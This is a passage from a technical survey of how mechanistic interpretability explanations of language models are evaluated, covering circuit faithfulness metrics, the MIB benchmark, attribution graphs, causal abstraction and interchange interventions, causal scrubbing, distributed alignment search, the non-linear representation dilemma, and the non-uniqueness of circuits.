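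Some of this variation comes from asking different questions, and some from a weakness in the measure. Miller and colleagues illustrate the effect of different questions with a tiny transformer whose program they know, because software compiled it directly into the weights. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical value, so the connection can be left out. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and all three fell short. But the methods used or approximated resample ablation, and adapted versions of them perfectly recovered the circuit that resample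 ablation requires.

The score of the 26-head circuit also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the mean, even though a larger sample doesn't change the question being tested. A figure such as 87% therefore means little without the full procedure used to calculate it.

### A benchmark for methods that find circuits

Fixing the procedure in advance at least makes comparisons fair. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), does this for methods that search for circuits automatically. (A separate track covers methods that locate a single variable inside a network.) The tasks are the Mary and John task, two-digit addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and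 each is tested only on tasks it can do reasonably well. Every input comes with a fixed counterfactual input, which supplies the replacement activations.

Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full network, and $\varnothing$ the network with every component ablated. In an invented case, the full network has a logit difference of 3.5, the circuit 2.9 and the fully ablated network 0.5. Then $f = 2.4/3.0 = 0.8$, whereas simply dividing 2.9 by 3.5 would give 0.83. The correction is much larger when the counterfactual has the opposite answer. If the fully ablated network scores −3.5 and the circuit scores 0, simple division gives 0, but $f = 3.5/7 = 0.5$, because the circuit has brought the output halfway back.

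A search method usually ranks the connections by importance, and the user decides how many to keep. To stop that decision from affecting the comparison, Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and draw a curve. They compute two scores from it:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert\,dk$$

$C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the connections. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. If one method's circuits score 1.3 at almost every size and another's score 0.9, the first method is better on CPR (1.3 against 0.9) and the second is better on CMD (0.1 against 0.3). CPR suits a researcher looking for whatever helps the model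 output "Mary", since leaving out the negative name movers raises the score. CMD suits a researcher who wants to explain everything the model does, which means including components that work against that output.

Both scores weight all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with less than a tenth of the connections make up only a tenth of the range. A method could do poorly on these small circuits, which are the ones a person might hope to understand, and still get a good score.

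The most direct way to rank connections is to patch each one separately and measure the effect, but this is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients. A variant called EAP-IG-inputs makes the estimates more accurate by averaging the gradients over several steps between the two inputs. The table gives CMD scores for some of the methods; lower scores are better.

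| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, counterfactual ablation | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
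| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.76 |

EAP-IG-inputs did best on average on both scores. Information flow routes, which keep connections between components with similar activations and involve no intervention, sometimes did no better than chance. It is more surprising that the exact method failed on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it takes a lot of compute, but they also point out that the effect of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Counterfactual ablation did better than mean ablation partly because the benchmark tests circuits with counterfactual ablation.

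The benchmark also includes a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to use a known circuit, to check whether methods rank that circuit's connections above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. A variant called EAP-IG-activations scored highest, at 0.81. Patching each connection scored 0.28, although it had the best CMD score of these methods on GPT-2 small. A method that reproduces one model's output well therefore may not find the right connections in another.

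*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight new methods. One team averaged the rankings of four existing methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the names task with GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. Another team filtered out connections that help on one sample of inputs and hurt on the next. Its CMD scores were especially good, although the baselines on the names task were already so close to 0 that they left little room for improvement. On the colour questions with Llama, its CMD was 0.45, much worse than the 0.09 of plain EAP. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, and many combinations of method, task and model have no result. The high CPR scores need careful reading, because a score of 2.43 means that the circuits, averaged over all sizes, favoured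 the right answer far more strongly than the model they came from.

### How researchers check attribution graphs

The benchmark's circuits consist mostly of whole heads and MLPs, and each describes how a model does a task across many inputs. An attribution graph, such as the one for Dallas and Austin, has features as its nodes and describes how a model arrived at one token on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic makes these graphs.

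Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder, a set of features that each read the activations at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. They train the features to reproduce the MLP outputs with few features active at a time. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model, which is easier to read than the original but differs from it. For a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement's most probable next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, from which they had excluded the easiest tokens.

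To study one prompt, they add an error node at each layer to supply the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction. They also fix the attention patterns at their values in the original run. The output then matches the original exactly, but this is not evidence for the graph, because error nodes would also compensate for useless features. Error nodes show how much is missing, but they have no label and no inputs, so an explanation cannot be traced back past one. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

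The graph is therefore a hypothesis, and researchers test it by intervening on the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this for the Dallas prompt in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They grouped and labelled the features before measuring any effects. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left those for "say a capital" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for an intermediate step, but it does not show that the step was the only route. The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

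Such experiments can fail because of what Lindsey and colleagues call mechanistic unfaithfulness, in which the replacement model gets the right output through steps that do not exist in the original. The procedure also holds the activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically and are weak evidence for it. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the original model's output.

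Ameisen and colleagues also measured the agreement more broadly. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The case studies use coarser tests, in which researchers usually change a whole group of features at the layer where the effect is largest and check whether other groups become more or less active. The graphs' much more precise predictions remain mostly untested.

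Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph does not explain why the model attends to a particular word. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph only traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". The sentence about Mary and John would probably present the same problem, since its circuit mainly directs attention to "Mary".

Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that attribution graphs give them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The published case studies come from these successes. Outsiders can now try the method on other models with the software in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

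### A common scheme for evaluation

Scores for the 26-head circuit and for an attribution graph are hard to compare because they measure different things under similar names. In their survey of interpretability, Barez and colleagues propose evaluating all such explanations on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between the two across inputs |
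| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of inputs on which ablating them has an effect above a set threshold |
| Stability | Does the finding survive new random seeds, settings and paraphrases? | Variation in the effect across paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance lost without them, and performance kept with only them |
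| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation? | Accuracy at predicting the model on new inputs, with and without it |

Wang and colleagues' faithfulness is called sufficiency here and is part of causal validity. Necessity is 1 minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. Removing the name mover heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, so their necessity is 0.05, although these heads normally write the answer. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect across the target and some control behaviours. If ablating a circuit lowers performance by 3 points on the target and by 0.5 on each of two controls, its specificity is 0.75.

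The scheme's main additions are stability, specificity and human interpretability, which the three original criteria do not cover. It also requires researchers to compare a circuit with random, equally sized sets of components, and to report results on all five dimensions instead of only the favourable ones. Measuring the share of inputs on which a circuit matters would help reveal the variation between sentences that an average hides. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, studies with human participants are expensive, and results may depend on the task. They also say that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once.

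The scheme's test of completeness is less demanding than the one Wang and colleagues used. Its necessity test removes the whole circuit, which would reveal a second complete mechanism elsewhere in the network. It does not require a search for the subset whose removal makes the circuit and the model diverge most, which is the test the 26-head circuit failed. The formulas for necessity and sufficiency also don't specify the replacement activations, so two studies could follow the scheme and still test different things about the same circuit.

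## Algorithms: does the network compute what the explanation says?

Researchers can find the right circuit and still be wrong about what its parts do. Suppose a small network adds three digits, and ablation tests confirm which components produce the answer. Those components might add the first two digits and then the third, add the last two and then the first, or look up each answer in a memorised table. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers can state the explanation as an algorithm and map each of its variables to some of the network's activations. The explanation is correct if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a general theory of interpretability, intended to guard against "just-so" stories unrelated to the model's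 workings.

### Matching interventions

For a network $N$ and an algorithm $H$, the condition is

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $i$ is an intervention on the network, and $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the values of all the variables after the computation finishes. The function $\tau$ translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates the intervention. The result must be the same whether researchers intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm under it.

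*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition leaves open where the network represents each variable. A stronger condition, constructive causal abstraction, requires each variable to have its own set of neurons, shared with no other variable, and its own function from their activations to its values. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a hand-built network that compares inputs. One neuron computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and another computes $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the first two inputs. Both activations are 0 if these inputs are the same, and only one is 0 if they differ, so the two neurons together can represent the variable "the first two inputs are the same", which is true when the two activations are equal.

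Researchers can't check every intervention on a large network, so they usually rely on interchange interventions. Suppose the hypothesis is that the three-digit network computes $S$, the sum of the first two digits, and then adds the third. The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), records the activation assigned to $S$, and inserts it into a run on (1, 2, 3). In the algorithm, $S$ changes from 3 to 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

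An output of 12 is weak evidence for this hypothesis, because the output would also be 12 (1 + 11) if the activation carried the sum of the last two digits instead. Taking the activation from a run on (4, 5, 7) separates the two hypotheses.

| What the copied activation carries | Output with a copy from (4, 5, 6) | Output with a copy from (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
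| The first digit | 9 | 9 |
| The sum of the first two digits | 12 | 12 |
| The sum of the last two digits | 12 | 13 |
| The sum of all three digits | 15 | 16 |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the intervention:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[N_{\Pi_X \leftarrow c}(b) = H_{X \leftarrow c}(b)\right]$$

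For each pair in the dataset $D$, $b$ is the input being run and $c$ is the input that supplies the new value. $X$ is the variable, and $\Pi_X$ is the set of activations assigned to it. The bracket is 1 when the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

Whether a score is good depends on the pairs of inputs used. Mueller and colleagues test whether models add two-digit numbers using a variable for the carried 1. Inserting the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, into 17 + 25 should change the output from 42 to 32. With random pairs, the intervention should leave the output unchanged about half the time, so copying an activation that the network ignores would score about 50%. Mueller and colleagues therefore choose half of their pairs so that the output has to change, which lowers that score to about 25%.

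Even an IIA of 100% would not establish causal abstraction, because the score compares only final outputs, not the other variables, and uses only activations that real inputs produce. Mueller and colleagues also leave out inputs that the model gets wrong, so their scores are not evidence about how its errors arise.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a test that replaces activations only in ways that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true. For the hypothesis that the network computes $S$ and then adds the third digit, the steps are:

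1. Pick a reference input at random, such as (1, 2, 3), for which the correct answer is 6.
2. For the component assigned to $S$, pick another input whose first two digits add up to 3, such as (0, 3, 8), and use the component's activation on that input.
3. For the component assigned to the third digit, do the same with an input that also ends in 3, such as (7, 7, 3).
4. For components that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, use their activations on a random input, such as (9, 1, 4).
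5. Compute the output from this mixture and measure the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct answer. Repeat many times and take the average.

The full method is recursive. In step 2, it rebuilds the activation from the components that feed into it, each with its own replacement, instead of copying the activation directly. Since $S$ does not depend on the third digit, any information about that digit that reaches the component comes from a random input.

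The interchange test changes the variable's value, and the output should change from 6 to 12. Causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose replacements that keep every variable's value the same, so the output should stay at 6.

Researchers often report the result as the share of the loss that the hypothesis recovers:

$$\text{recovered loss} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

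$L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the outputs have no connection to the inputs. If $L_{\text{random}}$ is 2.1, the model's own loss is 0.1, and the scrubbed loss is 0.5, then the hypothesis recovers 1.6/2.0, or 80%.

A low figure shows that some replacements were not harmless, so the hypothesis is probably wrong or incomplete, but the figure doesn't show where. The mixture may also combine activations that never occur together, and the network's response may then have little to do with its usual mechanism.

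A hypothesis can score highly and explain nothing. For example, the hypothesis that every component depends on the whole input allows no replacements, so it recovers 100% of the loss. The method also tests only whether a component groups inputs in the same way as the variable, so a component that stored $18 - S$ would pass as one that stored $S$. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis. As with circuit scores, a good average can also hide poor results on individual inputs.

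The figure is therefore most useful for comparing hypotheses that differ in how much they claim. Redwood's researchers studied a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They began with the claim that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that there are as many opening as closing parentheses and that the string starts with an opening one, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The researchers then added the claim that the first two heads read only one position in the string, where an earlier head has recorded the proportion of opening parentheses. Each added claim permits more replacements, so a loss that stays low becomes stronger evidence.

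### Searching for a variable with distributed alignment search

Both tests need a hypothesis about where the network represents each variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers who test the wrong locations may miss a structure that the network has. Individual neurons are often the wrong locations, because trained networks tend to spread a variable over many of them.

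In the three-digit network, let $t$ be the third digit, and suppose two neurons hold $h_1 = 0.6S + 0.8t$ and $h_2 = 0.8S - 0.6t$. The later layers compute $1.4h_1 + 0.2h_2$, which equals $S + t$. If a researcher copies $h_1$ from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3), the output is 14.4. Copying $h_2$ instead gives 6.6. But the combination $0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2$ equals $S$, so copying the value along that direction, while leaving the value along the perpendicular direction unchanged, gives 12.

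Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of directions, and the method learns an orthogonal matrix $W$, which rotates or reflects the axes without stretching them. The activation after an intervention is

$$h' = W^{\top}\left(P\,W h_c + (I - P)\,W h_b\right)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the activations on the two inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $P$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts $W$ until the network's outputs after interventions match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network itself does not change. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs that were not in the training data.

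Mueller and colleagues' benchmark compares DAS with methods that take a fixed set of units, either neurons or sparse autoencoder features, and learn which ones to copy. The simplest baseline copies the whole activation vector at one position. The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Position of the answer, Llama-3.1 | Continent of a city, Llama-3.1 | Carried 1, Llama-3.1 | Carried 1, Gemma-2 |
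|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) | 32 (44) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) | 29 (35) |

The first column comes from the multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object. The hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the right answer in the list and then retrieves the letter at that position. To separate these two variables, Mueller and colleagues use pairs of questions with different letters and different answer positions. Suppose the answer to the second question is in second place. Copying that position into the model's run on the first question should make it answer with the first question's second letter, whereas copying the retrieved letter should make it answer with the letter from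 the second question. Copying the whole vector moves both variables together. In its best layer, this method scores 100% for the retrieved letter but much lower for the position.

DAS had the highest average for every variable except the carried 1 in Gemma-2, partly because it is the only method that can construct new directions to fit the hypothesis. More surprisingly, sparse autoencoder features generally did no better on these variables than the raw neurons they replace. The comparison used publicly available autoencoders trained without knowledge of the tasks, so it does not rule out better results from other autoencoders.

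The carried 1 was hard to find with any method. Gemma-2's scores were at chance, and Llama-3.1's were only slightly better. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may encode it in a way that no set of directions can isolate. These possibilities can't be distinguished using IIA, because a low score may result from either a wrong algorithm or the wrong kind of map.

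Arad and colleagues describe a team in the 2025 competition that added non-linear functions to DAS training. On questions about cities, the team's simpler method raised Llama-3.1's average score from 75 to 84% for the continent, from 58 to 70% for the country and from 63 to 72% for the language. A more flexible version did about as well on the cities and raised the score for answer position from 77 to 81%. For the carried 1, the simpler method scored 53%, compared with 54% for plain DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible maps may learn to compute a variable themselves instead of finding it in the model.

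### The non-linear representation dilemma

DAS uses linear maps, but causal abstraction does not require them. A network could encode a variable in a curved pattern that only a nonlinear map would capture. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes trivial without any restriction on the maps. If five conditions hold, unrestricted maps can perfectly align any algorithm that solves a task with any network that solves it.

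For example, suppose the three-digit network is only a memorised table, with a different activation for each of the 1,000 inputs. A complex enough map can identify the input from the activation, compute the sum of the first two digits, and translate the activation into that sum plus a record of the input. When the researcher inserts the 9 from (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3), the result is a 9 combined with a record of (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any activation that leads to the output 12. The network passes the test without adding 4 and 5, because the map does the addition.

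| Condition of the proof | What it contributes | How plausible it is |
|---|---|---|
| The possible inputs form a list, even if an endless one | Leaves unused activations for combinations that never occur | True of text and digital images |
| Every layer gives different inputs different activations | Lets the map recognise the input | Almost certain in untrained transformers, ignoring rounding, and roughly true of trained ones |
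| At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output | Lets the map produce the output the algorithm requires | Can fail in theory with a large vocabulary, but seems to hold in practice |
| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order | Gives each variable a location | Likely for large networks and short algorithms |
| The network solves the task | Makes the outputs match before any intervention | Usual in studies of this kind |

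Of the theorem's conditions, a real mechanism is most likely to break the second. If a layer kept only $S$ and the third digit, (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) would have the same activation there. The last two digits add up to 5 in the first input and 4 in the second, so no map could recover that sum from this layer, and the test would correctly reject an algorithm that needed it there. The theorem therefore does not apply to networks that discard information in this way, though large language models seem to keep most of their information.

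The theorem also covers only interventions with values that the network can produce from real inputs. The full definition of causal abstraction is stricter, but IIA uses the same restricted interventions as the theorem, so this restriction does not exempt IIA from the result.

A perfect map may exist but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps to test how well they worked in practice. In one task, a network sees two pairs of items and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or differ in both. With linear maps, IIA fell sharply at the third layer of a trained network. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect at every layer, so it no longer seemed to show where the network held the variables. Even on a randomly initialised network, the most complex map reached over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing between the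 two possible outputs.

The same happened with language models that had to choose between two names. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm with a single variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised Pythia models. They also aligned it with the two smallest models after training, although these never learned the task. None of these networks meets the fifth condition, so the problem extends beyond the cases the proof covers.

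The exception was an algorithm that copies the first item in the comparison task and computes the answer from it. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the item's identity seemed to be present in the activations. A low score can therefore depend on the map's capacity as well as on the network.

### Restricting, testing and penalising the maps

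The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers had found no variable in a pretrained large language model that was causally active but encoded non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do contain such variables. These findings support linearity as a working assumption, but not as part of the definition of a correct explanation. Researchers who search for variables only with linear maps cannot use their results to show that networks encode information linearly. Linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can learn some of the task themselves. Several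 algorithms may still fit the same network, as exhaustive searches of very small networks have shown.

Another remedy is to penalise complex maps. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, classifiers trained to read information from activations, because a powerful probe can learn the answer itself. Their proposals included measuring how much a probe can memorise and reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity. Complexity does seem informative for maps too, since simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as the largest Pythia model trained. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. If one algorithm scores 85% with a linear map and another scores 99% with a small non-linear one, the scores don't establish which algorithm the network uses.

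A more demanding test uses new inputs that differ from the training examples in ways the algorithm treats as irrelevant. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA on the new names was low. A map that had found how the model represents the order of names should have worked with any names. Testing on unseen examples of the same kind is not enough, since the maps that scored so well on untrained networks had also passed that test. Researchers' choice of new inputs depends on how widely they think the explanation should apply.

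Geiger, Harding and Icard make this the basis of their reply to the dilemma. They compare the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under simple definitions of computation, almost any physical object counts as running almost any program. David Chalmers answered that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations. The new theorem is stronger because the result is trivial even with that requirement. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, if maps are unrestricted, a network that meets the conditions implements every algorithm for its task in a minimal sense. They deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation, because people usually want to know what a network will do on new inputs or after further training.

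This reply keeps causal abstraction as a test of control and adds prediction as a separate requirement. For the memorised table, the algorithm that adds the first two digits and then the third would correctly predict the effect of every interchange on the 1,000 inputs, given the right map. But someone relying on that algorithm might also expect the network to add 12, 5 and 3, and the table has no entry for them.

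## Can two incompatible explanations both pass?

One explanation of the three-digit network is that it adds the first two digits and then the third. Another is that it adds the last two and then the first. If both passed every test, researchers would have no reason to report either one as the network's algorithm. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if, under stated assumptions, only one value is consistent with the data. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the idea to interpretability, where identifiability means that only one explanation of a behaviour passes a given set of tests.

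Two different explanations can both be true. For example, "it adds the digits" and "these neurons hold the sum of the first two" describe the same computation at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

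*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formal version. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis linked activity in a dead fish to human emotions.) It defines the average error of an explanation $e$ as

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D(q(N), S_e(q))\right]$$

Here $q$ is a question about the network $N$, such as what it would output if a certain activation changed, and $\mu$ sets how often each question comes up. $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ predicts, and $D$ measures how far it is from the true answer. When the questions are interchange interventions and every wrong prediction counts as an error of 1, the average error $L_\mu$ is 1 minus IIA. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest average error, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore. Identifiability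 therefore depends on the questions and the permitted explanations as well as on the network. If some explanation answers every question perfectly, dropping questions can increase the number of explanations that tie with it but cannot reduce it.

### A network small enough to check every explanation

The exclusive-or function outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose a network computes it with three neurons, $h_1 = a+b$, $h_2 = \max(0, a+b-1)$ and $h_3 = \max(0, 1-a-b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the inputs. The output is $0.6h_1 - 1.6h_2 - 0.4h_3 + 0.4$, and anything above 0.5 counts as 1.

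| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output | Output without $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit without $h_3$ and the full network both give the right answer for every input, so both pass a test of whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour. The full network can also be interpreted in more than one way. The neuron $h_2$ is active when both inputs are 1, and $h_3$ is active when neither is. $h_1$ has three values, so a researcher who wants a yes-or-no variable has to choose where to divide them. If the division is between 0 and 1, $h_1$ means "at least one", and the network computes "at least one, but not both". If it is between 1 and 2, $h_1$ means "both", and the network computes "not both, and not neither". Both interpretations predict every output correctly.

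An interchange intervention can separate these two readings. Copying $h_1$ from the run on (0, 1) into the run on (0, 0) raises the output to 0.6, which counts as 1. This should happen if $h_1$ means "at least one". If it means "both", that variable has the same value for the two inputs, so the output should have stayed at 0.

Méloux and colleagues trained a slightly larger network on exclusive-or, with two layers of three neurons, and searched it exhaustively in two ways. First, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit that made no errors, they listed the ways of assigning a logic gate to every neuron so that its value followed from the values of the neurons feeding into it. Second, they took two algorithms for exclusive-or and used IIA to test which groups of neurons could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps.

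| What might be unique | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | No errors when run alone | 85 circuits passed |
| The reading of a circuit | Gates consistent with the activations | About 536 readings per circuit, on average |
| The algorithm | IIA of 100% | Both candidates passed |
| The location of an algorithm | IIA of 100% | 159 mappings passed, across the two algorithms |

The search through circuits alone gave 45,543 explanations. That number overstates how many wholly different mechanisms there are, because a circuit with a harmless extra neuron counts as another circuit. But choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. The interchange test, which rejects one of the readings in the invented network, also accepted two algorithms in many locations.

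Larger networks had more valid explanations. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This may matter for language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues could not search a large network exhaustively, but they trained a bigger one to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

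### Different circuits for the same task in language models

Finding a second circuit for the same task is enough to show that a language model's circuit is not unique. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that does the Mary and John task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. Each ranked the right name higher on every test sentence, even with all other connections set to zero. On eight other benchmarks, the overlap between two accurate circuits was 5 to 11%.

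Despite these low percentages, 20 circuits for the names task all shared a core of 11 connections, and those 11 alone gave the right name more than 90% of the time. Three of them, which form a path through the first MLP and one attention head, gave the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing the three from the circuits lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, close to chance. Chen and colleagues still deny that this core is indispensable, because they found accurate circuits without it when they treated the two possible name orders as separate tasks. Their test is also lenient, because a circuit passes if it scores the right name higher by any amount. The original test of the 26-head circuit instead compared the size of the difference with the full model's.

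Circuits with different connections may do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task. The model receives five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again, and should then produce the target. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words from four frequency ranges and a mixture of all four. In the largest model, circuits from different ranges shared 37% of their connections on average, while circuits from different samples of the same range shared only 39%, so most of the variation had nothing to do with frequency.

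Some connections appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range and looked specialised. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the connections common to all ranges, the gain in accuracy on the other ranges was 81 to 97% of the gain on the range the added connections came from. The researchers also copied activations at the final position from a prompt in one range into a prompt in another. In all but the smallest model, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same range.

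To check whether these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers that used two separate mechanisms. Depending on the first token, the transformer had to copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Connections specific to one mechanism did not help with the other's task, so the tests can detect a difference when it is clear.

The finding covers differences in word frequency, and other differences between inputs may matter more. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. Each circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. When neither circuit works on the other variant, the model may be using a different mechanism for each.

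### Could two analysts file the same statement?

The EU AI Act gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. It also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) uses such a filing to test circuit evidence, asking whether two competent analysts who studied the same model with the same software, but made different reasonable choices, would file compatible statements.

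Mahale preregistered and ran 15,840 analyses of GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. The analyses used different combinations of published methods for scoring connections, ablating them, measuring performance, setting a size threshold and choosing prompts. Of these analyses, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of whether the behaviour lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed.

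The main result is the flip rate, which is the chance that two analyses picked at random disagree:

$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\cdot\frac{n_c - 1}{N - 1}$$

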